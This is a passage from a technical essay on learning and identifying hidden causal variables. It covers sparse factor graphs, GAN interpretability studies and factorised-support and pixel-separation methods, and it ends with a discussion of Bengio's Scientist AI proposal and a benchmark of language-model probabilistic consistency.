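The comparison with pixels overstates the advantage of high-level variables. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so three neighbours often predict a pixel quite well. But they predict poorly across the edge of an object, and no three pixels are enough to predict where a ball will be a second later, so high-level variables still have some advantage.

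The sentence about the ball shows that a useful rule can involve few concepts, but not that "ball" takes part in few rules. People can also say that balls bounce, roll downhill, break windows and amuse dogs. If a language had 10,000 concepts and a separate short sentence for every pair, each of its 49,995,000 rules would involve only two concepts, so the graph would satisfy Bengio's definition of sparsity. But every concept would share a factor with all 9,999 others, so the graph would be as dense as a graph of pairs can be and would guarantee no conditional independence.

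Small rules still restrict the joint distribution. If the 10,000 concepts are binary, the factors for all the pairs have about 200 million entries, while specifying an unrestricted joint distribution takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 numbers. But such a graph links every pair, so it wouldn't help a method that relies on missing links to discover variables.

Goyal and Bengio offer a partial answer, which is that they expect most rules to be general. "If X is human and hungry, X looks for food" applies to every person, and one law of gravity accounts for all 36 links among the Sun and the eight planets. A learner may therefore need only a few rules to learn a dense graph. Bengio also wants the learner to use attention to explore only the parts of the graph relevant to its current goal, instead of writing out the whole graph. The brain may also create new factors when it needs them. Small rules may well be enough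 for this kind of reasoning. But this supports a way of storing and using knowledge, and doesn't establish whether concepts have few direct links.

It is also hard to tell from the length of a sentence how many variables a rule involves. "A dropped ball reaches the ground" is true only if nobody catches the ball, no table is in the way and it isn't full of helium. Speakers leave out these conditions because listeners take them for granted. Bengio acknowledges that a sentence carries less information than the thought behind it, and that its interpretation depends on context.

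The sentences we hear also aren't a fair sample of the relationships in the world. Bengio himself says that people don't bother to communicate weak statements, so everyday speech will overrepresent short, strong rules. Goyal and Bengio suggest that the limits of working memory match a sparse world, but those limits might instead exist because a larger working memory would require too many of the brain's resources.

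### Changes in a sentence, and forks with knives

Another argument from language is that people can often explain a change in one sentence, such as "someone locked the door". Goyal and Bengio call this a very strong clue that changes are sparse. They add that people invent new words when they can't explain a change with a few existing ones, and that each new word corresponds to a new hidden variable. For example, in the electrical network above, a cold night alters every component. If temperature is added as a variable, the cold night directly changes only the temperature, and the components respond to it by their usual rules.

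But a short explanation can describe a large change. "She moved to Japan" is four words long, but the move changes the language she hears, the food she can buy and the side of the road people around her drive on. If people can invent a word for anything that happens, they can describe any change briefly, however many mechanisms it alters. The argument is more convincing when the new variable also explains other things. Temperature, for example, also explains why ponds freeze and why milk goes sour.

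The remaining argument is that named concepts are plainly related, as tables and chairs are. Bengio gives the example of forks and knives, which appear together in likely statements such as "she was eating with her knife and fork". Such examples are evidence against independence but much weaker evidence for sparsity, because forks and knives would also appear together if every concept were directly linked to every other.

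Goyal and Bengio accept that one can transform dependent variables into independent ones, such as the noise variables of a causal model, but they object that the new variables would no longer correspond to words or change only a few at a time.

### Why the authors prefer factors to arrows

Most research on causality uses directed acyclic graphs, in which every link is an arrow and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Goyal and Bengio give two main reasons for preferring a factor graph.

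First, many rules can apply to the same variable. For instance, a ball may roll because someone kicks it, because it is on a slope or because the wind is blowing. A factor graph can give each rule its own factor. In a directed graph, the mechanism for rolling is a single conditional distribution given all three causes. If each cause is either present or absent, the table for this distribution has eight rows, and with 20 causes it would have 1,048,576. Combining the rules also makes changes look larger than they are. If someone puts up a windbreak, only the rule about wind changes, but in the directed graph this counts as a change to the whole mechanism.

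The other reason to use a factor graph instead of a directed acyclic graph is that some variables can cause each other. Goyal and Bengio's example is voltage and current at equilibrium. A battery fixes the voltage, which determines the current, but some power supplies fix the current, which determines the voltage. An acyclic graph can have an arrow between the two in only one direction, whereas a factor graph can represent Ohm's law, V = IR, as one factor that contains voltage, current and resistance.

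A factor graph's own disadvantage is that its scores don't show what an intervention will do. In the example of the four concepts, suppose f₃ gives rooms with both a table and a fork a score of 9 instead of 4. Forks become more common in rooms with tables, as intended. But the probability of a table also rises, from 1/2 to 2/3, because every combination with both now has a higher score. In reality, laying more forks on tables doesn't create more tables. The causal mechanism P(F | T) avoids this problem because its probabilities add up to one for each value of T.

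Goyal and Bengio suggest labelling each variable in a causal factor as a cause or an effect, which restores the causal arrows. This is simple if one rule determines the effect. If several do, as with the rolling ball, the learner has to rescale their scores together to get a proper conditional distribution. Each rule can keep its own parameters, but the rules are no longer fully separate.

### Evidence from image generators

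Goyal and Bengio also cite evidence from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. The random numbers are independent by construction. Goyal and Bengio report that they generally have no meaning that a word or short phrase could express, whereas many of the generator's units a few layers closer to the image have such a meaning.

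Their source is *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied generators of indoor and outdoor scenes. A separate program marked the objects in each generated image. The researchers then scored how well a unit matched each type of object by taking the area where the unit was active and the area of the object, and dividing their overlap by the total area they covered. One unit in a dining room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material and shape. Of the 512 units in its layer, 31 matched tables or parts of them. To test causation, the researchers switched off a set of units linked to trees in a generator of church scenes. The trees disappeared and the buildings remained.

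In a generator with 14 internal layers, many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. In the first layer, only two units matched anything well, and both were biased towards the ceiling. But this layer is one step after the inputs, which Bau and colleagues could not score because their measure requires a map of where in the image a unit is active.

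Using this result as evidence against independence has a more serious problem. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *GANSpace* that the usual inputs have no preferred directions, so their coordinate axes are no different from random ones. The same unknown rotation prevents independent component analysis from recovering Gaussian sources. We should therefore expect the individual inputs to be meaningless even if the images have independent, nameable causes.

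Some other directions in the input space are meaningful. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score them for pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. They found that each attribute corresponds to a direction, and modelled its score as a multiple of nᵀz, where n is the unit vector in that direction and z is the vector of inputs. The correlation between two scores is then n₁ᵀn₂, which is zero if the directions are at right angles and 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart. A generator with independent inputs can therefore represent correlated attributes by making each one a mixture of inputs. To change the first attribute without the second, Shen and colleagues move along n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂.

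*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) provides better evidence against a fixed, independent distribution. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. Independent inputs for gender and hair length would still produce such men, so the generator has to distort how inputs map to features to avoid that combination. Karras and colleagues note that artificial data sets for studying disentanglement do not show this problem, because they contain every combination of factors equally often.

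They solved this by adding a network that first turns the inputs into intermediate variables, whose distribution it can learn. They then tested how well a flat boundary in each space separates images with and without each of 40 attributes. The inputs of a traditional generator scored 10.78 and the intermediate variables of the new design scored 3.61, where lower is better. The new design also included other changes, but adding only the extra network to a traditional generator gave intermediate variables that scored 6.52, so much of the improvement didn't depend on those changes.

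However, the variables in a learned distribution need not be strongly dependent. Härkönen and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the intermediate variables of StyleGAN2, a later version of this generator, and found that the resulting coordinates were nearly independent and not Gaussian. For faces, the first coordinate mainly controlled apparent gender, but the second mixed gender with head rotation.

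The concepts themselves still depended on one another in the images. When Härkönen and colleagues made a car look sportier, its background changed to a more open road, and a control that added wrinkles to adult faces had no significant effect on a child's. These relationships count against the expectation that each concept has its own independent coordinate. They don't establish that the links are sparse, because none of the four GAN studies measured how many other concepts each concept directly depends on.

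## Weaker assumptions that allow the variables to be correlated

Some researchers let the explanatory variables be strongly correlated without assuming that they have few direct links. They restrict which combinations of values can occur or how the variables affect the observations, or they collect extra data about the concepts they want.

### Every combination is possible

The support of a distribution is the set of values whose probability (or density) is above zero. Variables have factorised support if every value of each can occur with every combination of values of the others:

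supp(z₁, …, zₙ) = supp(z₁) × … × supp(zₙ).

Independent variables always have factorised support, but dependent variables can have it too, because it only requires every combination of their values to occur, however rarely. In the earlier example about rooms, the variables for tables and chairs share 0.35 bits of information, yet all four combinations occur, the rarest in 6 per cent of rooms. "Dog" and "animal" do not have factorised support, because nothing is a dog without being an animal.

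Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derive factorised support from a causal assumption. They suppose that the variables do not affect one another but may have common causes, as an animal's genes affect both its fur colour and its number of legs. The range of one variable could then depend on another only if a common cause restricted it. They exclude this by assuming that each variable can take all its usual values whatever values the common causes take. This condition is sufficient but not necessary for factorised support. For example, if the type of room explains both tables and chairs, and only dining rooms have tables, the condition fails. The support is still factorised, because dining rooms can have tables, chairs, both or neither.

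A learner can use this property to reject wrong variables. In Wang and Jordan's example, z₁ lies between 1 and 2, z₂ lies between 0 and 2, and the rival variables are their sum and their difference, z₁ − z₂. If the sum is 4, both variables are at their maximum, so the difference must be 0. But if the sum is 2.5, the difference can be anything from −0.5 to 1.5. The range of the difference depends on the sum, so the rivals do not have factorised support. ICA can also tell an upright square from a tilted one, but it needs independent sources. Factorised support only requires the data to fill the rectangle, even if they are spread unevenly over it.

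Wang and Jordan measure violations by rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1 and finding the largest distance from any combination of values to the nearest one that can occur. This distance is 0 for z₁ and z₂, and about 0.47 for their sum and difference.

They also prove that variables with factorised support are unique up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each, so unlabelled data from one situation can be enough to identify them. The theorem has several further conditions, and other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version. One condition is that each variable ranges over a bounded interval. Gaussian variables don't meet it because they can take any value. Their sum and difference therefore have factorised support too, so the original variables are not unique.

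The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no variables such as "table" and "chair". If we replace "chair" with "exactly one of the two is present", all four combinations of values still occur. Separate variables for tables and chairs therefore satisfy factorised support, but a learner can't use it to choose them over the new pair.

### Training on correlated images

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, reached the same assumption separately, by relaxing statistical independence. In their example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, but a cow on sand is still possible. They require factorised support only for pairs of variables. Ten variables with ten values each have ten billion combinations, which no data set could cover, but only 4,500 combinations of two values.

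Their program encodes a batch of images. For each pair of coordinates, it combines every value of one with every value of the other and finds the combination farthest from its nearest actual code. Training minimises the sum of these distances plus the error in reconstructing the images. Without the reconstruction error, the program could give every image the same code and reduce all the distances to zero.

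Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on three sets of images with known factors, using up to 14 patterns of correlation between the factors, and tested them on images whose factors were uncorrelated. Their main score is 100 if each coordinate helps predict only one factor. The table gives median scores for the β-VAE, which favours independent coordinates, for the support criterion alone, and for the two together.

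| Images | Correlations in training | β-VAE | Support criterion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
| Shapes3D | Three pairs of factors | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| Shapes3D | One factor with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |
| DSprites | None | 32.2 | 34.9 | 49.9 |
| DSprites | One factor with all others | 11.4 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | None | 25.6 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
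| MPI3D | One factor with all others | 11.8 | 16.1 | 16.1 |

The last two columns agree for MPI3D because tuning switched off the β-VAE's own penalty. The support criterion improved the score in every row, but correlations still lowered the score considerably.

One likely reason is that the training data did not contain every combination of factor values. For a correlated pair, Roth and colleagues made the probability of a combination proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/2σ²), with factors scaled to run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1 for the three pairs in the table. A combination of opposite extremes is then e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², times as likely as one with equal values. It is possible in principle, but no realistic data set would include it.

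The method is also not guaranteed to find the right variables. Wang and Jordan's theorem applies to the joint support of all the variables, not to pairs, and Roth and colleagues say they still rely on the tendency of autoencoders to separate factors.

Factorised support fails when some combination of values is impossible. Wang and Jordan give the example of a rabbit in the sea, which they treat as impossible because rabbits cannot swim. In the earlier pendulum pictures, the light's position and the pendulum's angle restrict the shadow to a small range of positions. Nested categories, such as "dog" and "animal", are a bigger problem for human concepts because they are so common. A designer could use one variable for the kind of thing, with "dog" as one of its values, but the learner would then have no separate variable for "animal".

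### Variables that change separate pixels

We can also tell variables apart by what they change in the observations. Suppose a picture shows one ball on the left and another on the right, and s₁ and s₂ are their heights. Moving the left ball slightly changes only the pixels around it, and the same is true of the right ball. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, build several criteria on this idea. The strictest, which they call Type D, requires that for every scene and every pixel xₙ,

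(∂xₙ/∂s₁)(∂xₙ/∂s₂) = 0.

In any given scene, no pixel may depend on both variables, but each variable can affect different pixels in different scenes. If a variable is a block of several numbers, such as a ball's height and width, the condition applies to every pair of numbers from different blocks. The condition does not involve probabilities, so the balls can move up and down together almost all the time.

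A block must also be irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split in any scene into parts that affect separate pixels. Otherwise a learner could divide the block and recombine the parts in different ways.

Matthes and colleagues prove that these conditions are enough to recover the blocks. Suppose the true blocks are irreducible and satisfy Type D, and that a learned image generator reproduces all the images, has the same number of blocks and also satisfies Type D. If both generators are smooth and locally invertible, then around any scene each learned block is an invertible function of exactly one true block. Another theorem extends this to all scenes, under conditions on the set of possible scenes and on the learned generator.

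The proof is by contradiction. Learned blocks affect separate pixels, so if one true block were spread over two of them, it would split into parts that affect separate pixels. Irreducibility rules out such a split.

In the example of the balls, a model might instead learn the variables t₁ = s₁ + s₂ and t₂ = s₁ − s₂. Since s₁ = (t₁ + t₂)/2, the pixels around the left ball depend on both t₁ and t₂, so these variables fail the criterion. They fail even when s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian and ICA cannot find the right rotation.

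The method needs only unlabelled images, but in any scene, each variable must be able to change a little while the others stay fixed. Two balls joined by a rigid rod may not meet this condition. The theorem also separates objects but not their properties, because a ball's colour and size affect the same pixels and so belong to one block.

Type D also excludes shadows, reflections, transparency and objects that partly hide one another. In the pendulum pictures, for example, the light and the pendulum both affect the pixels of the shadow. Matthes and colleagues offer weaker criteria for such cases:

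| Criterion | What it allows | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type M | Two variables may share pixels if each also affects some that the other does not | An object is visible only through its reflection |
| Type S | Variables may share pixels if every way of mixing them would affect more pixels in total | For single-number variables, only if they share more than half their pixels |
| Type H₂ | The picture may be a sum of separate contributions, as with ideal transparent colours | One object hides part of another |

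Type M and Type H₂ need further conditions to guarantee recovery, and Type S is too hard to optimise directly. Matthes and colleagues used artificial data with controlled overlap to test a substitute for Type S that penalises pixels for responding to several blocks. It worked well when the overlap was small, but training was more likely to end in a poor solution when the overlap was larger.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, apply a similar idea to already-trained image models. They assume that the model's internal representation is an invertible linear function of the true variables, and look for directions that affect separate pixels. For instance, a bird's beak length and wingspan may be correlated, but they change different parts of a photograph. Under these assumptions, they prove that their method recovers each variable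 up to order and scale. They also propose a weaker criterion that lets the changes share pixels but requires them to be orthogonal. In their experiments, these methods matched the true variables up to 29 per cent better than competing ones.

### Concepts as directions in a representation

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, give up on recovering all the variables that generated the data. They argue that there may be too many to learn and that people may have no use for most of them. People also keep inventing concepts. For example, nobody needed a concept of mobile phones a hundred years ago.

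They suppose that an unknown function f produces each observation x from a list of numbers z, its representation, so that x = f(z). A concept is a linear map A, and x has the concept with value b if Az = b. The simplest concepts, which they call atoms, are single directions. If a is the direction for redness, the redness of an image is the inner product ⟨a, z⟩. "Small dark red objects" combines two atoms, one for size and one for redness. They base the definition on evidence that neural networks, including language models, represent many concepts in this way.

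To learn a concept, we need a data set selected for it. We could start with pictures of all kinds of objects and keep those that look dark red. Rajendran and colleagues model this selection as noisy, so that the density of z in the selected set is

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)²/2σ²).

Here, p is the density in the original collection, b is the redness we are looking for and σ is the size of the noise. An image whose redness differs from b by σ is 61 per cent as likely to be kept as one that matches exactly.

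Suppose we select one set for redness b₁ and another for redness b₂. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities is

log p_b₁(z) − log p_b₂(z) = ((b₁ − b₂)/σ²)⟨a, z⟩ + constant.

We can estimate this ratio from the pictures alone by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart, which lets us recover redness up to scale and a constant shift. If red objects tend to be large, selecting for redness also changes the distribution of sizes, but this doesn't affect the result because p(z) cancels, whatever correlations it contains.

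The main theorem extends this to n atoms, which typically require n + 2 data sets (the original collection and n + 1 selected ones). For example, seven data sets are enough to recover five atoms from a representation of 1,000 numbers, while recovering the whole representation would usually take about 1,000 data sets. The atoms must be linearly independent, and the selected sets must differ enough from one another. In particular, for any two atoms, some set must be selected for the first and not the second. The learner doesn't need to know which concepts each set was selected for.

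Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. With four concepts, a representation of eight numbers and a nonlinear f, the recovered values had an average correlation of 0.87 with the true ones.

In this approach, people choose what to select for, so the recovered variables are more likely to match human concepts, but the method cannot discover a concept that nobody selected for. It also cannot express a concept that is not linear in the representation. If "table" and "chair" are directions, "exactly one of the two" is not a linear function of them, so it would need its own direction. Finally, the method does not learn which concepts cause which. It could recover values for tables and chairs, but all three causal explanations of their dependence would remain possible.

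### Concept modulation models

Another way to get extra data is to observe the same system under several known conditions, such as different drug treatments. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common theory for many methods that do this. It extends *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026), which describes identifiability as the overlap of two sets of transformations of the concepts. The first set contains every transformation that a different mixing function could compensate for. The second contains every transformation that leads to another permitted distribution of concepts. In linear ICA, the first set contains every invertible matrix, the second contains the transformations that keep the variables independent, and Comon's theorem describes the overlap.

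In a concept modulation model, a condition a (an "attribute") determines a modulator, the modulator determines the distribution of the concepts c, and the concepts produce the observation. In Yi and colleagues' main example,

p(c | a) ∝ q(c) exp(⟨f(a), c⟩).

The modulator f(a) measures how strongly condition a favours high values of each concept. The density q is the same in every condition and may contain any correlations between the concepts. Yi and colleagues compare each condition with a reference condition a₀ using the log ratio of their densities, which they call the attribute potential. Because q cancels in the ratio, the attribute potential in this example is ⟨f(a) − f(a₀), c⟩ plus a constant.

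If there are k concepts and the differences f(a) − f(a₀) span k dimensions, the learner can recover the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift. This takes at least k + 1 conditions. The recovered variables may still mix the concepts, since a linear map can turn two concepts into their sum and difference. Separating them takes further assumptions, such as independence within each condition. If the differences span fewer dimensions, the learner can recover only the part of the concepts that lies in that span.

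Even mixed concepts can be enough to predict what happens under new conditions. Suppose we observe cells with no drug, with drug 1 and with drug 2, coded as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and f is linear in this code. Both drugs together have the code (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). Yi and colleagues prove that any two models of this kind that agree on the three observed conditions also agree on the combination.

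If drugs interact, the prediction for two drugs can fail, so we also have to test pairs. If ten drugs interact at most in pairs, 56 conditions (the untreated case, the ten single drugs and the 45 pairs) determine the distribution of observations for all 1,024 combinations.

The theory requires the same concept values to be possible in every condition. It therefore covers soft interventions and perfect interventions that replace a variable with random values, but not interventions that fix a variable at one value, such as painting a dark patch in place of the pendulum's shadow.

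## The proposal to name hidden variables in ordinary language

Most of the methods described so far produce variables without names, so people have to work out afterwards what each one represents. In Bengio's more recent research programme, Scientist AI, every variable is a sentence, and the system estimates the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio founded to build a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own.

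The programme keeps the expectation that good explanations have few direct causal links. The original argument for this was based on how people think and talk, but the newer one is based on the length of theories.

### Short theories and sparse graphs

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The system doesn't commit itself to one theory. It weights each by its posterior probability, which is proportional to

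2^(−L) × P(data | theory),

where L is the length of the theory in bits. The first factor is the prior, which halves with every extra bit.

Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that the system is unlikely to adopt a theory that contains a hidden agent. If adding an agent's goals to a theory takes ten extra bits, the prior falls by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the longer theory fits the data equally well and the two theories are the only candidates, the longer one has a posterior probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. They expect elaborate goals to take many more than ten bits.

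Each arrow in a causal graph also adds to the number of bits needed to specify the theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the prior to favour many simple mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible.

However, the penalty for an arrow is fixed, while the evidence for a real link grows with the data. In the earlier example, tables and chairs share 0.35 bits of information. If an arrow between them carries a ten-bit penalty, the evidence outweighs it after about 29 rooms. A weak link that improves guesses about a yes-or-no outcome from 50 to 60 per cent correct saves 0.029 bits per observation, so it outweighs the same penalty after about 344 observations. Given enough data, the prior removes only the links that don't help predict the data. If concepts have many direct links, the system should end up with a dense graph.

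A short theory can also describe a dense graph, as the law of gravity does for the Sun and planets. The length of a theory depends on the language we write it in, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose that language.

### Sentences as variables

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design, in which each variable is a statement in natural language, mathematics or code that is either true or false. "Hello!" is not a valid statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. Because there are infinitely many such statements, the design relies on a neural network to generalise to ones it has never seen, as language models already do.

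Before training, a process called contextualisation sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, if a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record contains only the fact that the website made the claim. Whether the Earth is flat is a separate, hidden variable. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this process but no finished algorithm.

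The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability of y. A second network, the Explainer, proposes a small set of hidden statements that could help answer the question, and can also propose a graph over them. The Predictor, not the Explainer, assigns probabilities to these statements.

A causal model of the whole world is now defined as a computer program that takes any variable and returns its mechanism, and the definition requires only that each variable have a finite number of direct causes. The Explainer's graph covers a single question, so it can be small even if each statement in it has thousands of links to statements outside it. Goyal and Bengio similarly wanted to use attention to explore only the relevant part of a factor graph.

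### One query, step by step

Suppose a blogger wrote in 2025 that compound C relieves headaches, and a user asks whether it does. Contextualisation turns the post into statement W, "The blogger wrote in 2025 that compound C relieves headaches." The user is asking about a different statement, X, "Compound C relieves headaches."

The Explainer might propose another hidden statement, A: "The blogger's aim was to sell compound C." It might also propose a graph with arrows from X and A to W, since people may write something because it is true or because it serves their aims.

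Using invented numbers, suppose that before anyone reads the post, X has probability 0.2, A has probability 0.5, and the two are independent. The probability that the blogger writes the post depends on both:

| Does the compound work? | Was the aim to sell it? | Probability of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 |
| No | No | 0.05 |

A well-trained Predictor would then give these answers. Given the post, the probability that the blogger was selling the compound is 0.75. If so, the probability that the compound works is still 0.2, because a seller would have written the same thing either way. If not, it is 0.8. The average is

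0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

With many hidden statements, the system can't sum over every combination of their truth values, so it samples some combinations from the Predictor and averages the results.

The Explainer is also used in training, where it must add a hidden statement about whether a claim is true whenever a record contains someone's claim. Most data are communication acts, so without this requirement the Predictor would have little practice at judging facts outside areas such as mathematics. In the recorded talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes this as forcing the model to commit to whether what the person said was true.

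One hidden statement can explain many records. If a second blogger independently makes the same claim, with the same probabilities as before, the probability that the compound works rises to 0.54. A third blogger raises it to 0.71. Bengio and colleagues expect the best causal models to include facts about the world because a model without them would have to explain each post separately.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

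The Predictor can also answer the user directly, without the Explainer. Its direct answer should then be 0.35 as well, because the law of total probability requires that

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where the sum is over the possible values z of the hidden variable. The training objective for Scientist AI penalises violations of this law. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven language models obey it without such training.

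In one test item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The hidden variable is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful (right 85 per cent of the time) or careless (right 55 per cent). The model has to judge which from the sources' track records and current reports. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.307. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

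Other items involved machine faults or claims with several parts. Some gave every number, while others used words such as "usually". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the model's own weighted average in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent judgments.

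| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 |
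| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.50 |

The persistent gap is a root mean square over a subset of the questions, so a few large gaps can raise it above the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek.

The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. The gaps were largest for claims with several parts and evidence described only in words. Gemini's average gap on these was 0.64, equivalent to the difference between 50 and 65 per cent. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap overall, but most of GLM's came from changes in wording. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap, while much of Gemini's would remain.

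Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A system could therefore use the gap to flag unreliable answers without access to the correct ones. But the weighted average, which comes from reasoning through the hidden variable, was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This is a concern for Scientist AI, which uses the Explainer partly to improve accuracy, although a Predictor trained to be consistent might do better. Potash supplied the hidden variables, so the test doesn't show whether a model can propose useful ones itself.

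### Where a variable's meaning comes from

A Predictor's probabilities can be perfectly consistent even if they are about something other than the sentences attached to them. For example, the Predictor might treat "Compound C relieves headaches" as if it meant "Most people who write about compound C say that it relieves headaches". Its answer to the user would then be wrong whenever popular opinion was wrong.

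Methods based on independence or sparse links need a recovery theorem to show that a learned coordinate matches a true variable. In Scientist AI, as Bengio explains in the talk, a piece of text gives each variable its meaning. This avoids some of the earlier ambiguities. The system doesn't have to choose between "There is a chair" and "Exactly one of the table and the chair is present", because both are valid statements. A variable that is only true or false also can't be stretched or rescaled. But this approach has to assume that the network uses words as people do.

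Bengio raised this problem when an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He said he had arguments that the meanings of hidden variables would not drift, but he couldn't completely rule out that they would. He suggested testing whether the meanings match those in an ordinary language model. This test could detect a large change in meaning, but it might miss the one in the example, because an ordinary model also learns mostly from what people write.

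In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply with an argument they call semantic anchoring. A hidden statement has to fit many kinds of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, contradictory claims and measurements. The same words name both the fact and the content of people's claims about it, so the simplest solution is to learn one meaning for both. A drifted meaning may fit some of the evidence, but it needs extra rules to fit the rest, and these make the theory longer. For example, if a clinical trial finds that compound C does nothing, the drifted meaning "most people say it works" still explains the blog posts but not the trial.

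This argument is convincing where people have measured the fact. It is weaker for the blogger's aim, because Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable. If the meaning of "The blogger's aim was to sell compound C" drifted to "A reader would suspect that the blogger's aim was to sell compound C", measurements might never reveal the difference. Bengio and colleagues say the system should be uncertain or decline to answer when a statement is weakly anchored, but a Predictor whose meanings have drifted could still be confident.

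Bengio and colleagues assume that the meanings are adequate but do not claim to have proved it. They suggest testing this by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, and whether the system gives different answers about "X" and "someone wrote X" when it should. They also accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which the Explainer would never reveal.

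### Learning causes without acting

One criticism of Scientist AI is that it will understand the world less well than systems that can explore, and that the developers of those systems will stay ahead. As with the tables and chairs, observed frequencies alone can't determine the causal arrows between statements. A system that acts can find them by experimenting. Scientist AI does not experiment, because its designers worry that training a system on the results of its actions would give it goals.

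The criticism is right that observations aren't enough without causal assumptions, but a fixed data set can include results from other people's experiments. The 2026 design also excludes causal models in which an effect comes before its cause.

With the right assumptions, observations can be enough. One of Potash's items describes 500 batteries. Of those charged slowly, 60 per cent kept most of their capacity, but technicians had used slow charging mainly for batteries from a newer, better production line. Correcting for this shows that only 53 per cent would keep most of their capacity if every battery were charged slowly. The language models made only two errors on such problems, one each by DeepSeek and GLM, which gave the uncorrected frequency. However, the prompt included the information that nothing except the production line affected both the choice of charger and the result. A Scientist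 AI would often have to discover such facts for itself.

When neither experiments nor reliable assumptions are available, the posterior should stay divided between the possible graphs. Under the 2025 plan, the system would suggest experiments to distinguish the graphs, and people would carry them out. This could supply the missing evidence, but it may well be slower than letting a system experiment on its own, so the worry about falling behind remains.

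## Whether dependent variables can be rewritten as independent ones

Every structural causal model contains a set of independent variables, its noise variables, and we can describe the same observations with those instead of the dependent variables. The independence and sparsity assumptions are therefore less contradictory than they seem, even though the first rules out links between the explanatory variables and the second only limits how many links there are.

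In the earlier pendulum pictures, only noise determines the light and the pendulum's angle, so we can write the shadow as S = f(u_L, u_A, u_S). A program could therefore generate every picture from three independent variables, the light, the angle and the bumps in the surface, without treating the shadow as a variable. Its mixing function would include the geometry of shadows as well as the optics of the camera. The same substitution works in any acyclic model. We start with the variables that have no causes and follow the arrows until every variable is a function of noise alone.

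Besides the objections about names and local changes mentioned earlier, Goyal and Bengio say in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* that the new variables would no longer have a sparse factor graph. They don't work through an example, so these claims are worth checking on a model simple enough to solve.

The rewriting is less useful for yes-or-no variables. Suppose tables lead people to bring in chairs, with the same probabilities as before. The noise variable for chairs could be a random number between 0 and 1, with a chair appearing if the number is below 0.8 in a room with a table, or below 0.1 in a room without one. If we see a table and a chair, we know only that the number was below 0.8, so we can't compute the noise from the table and chair variables.

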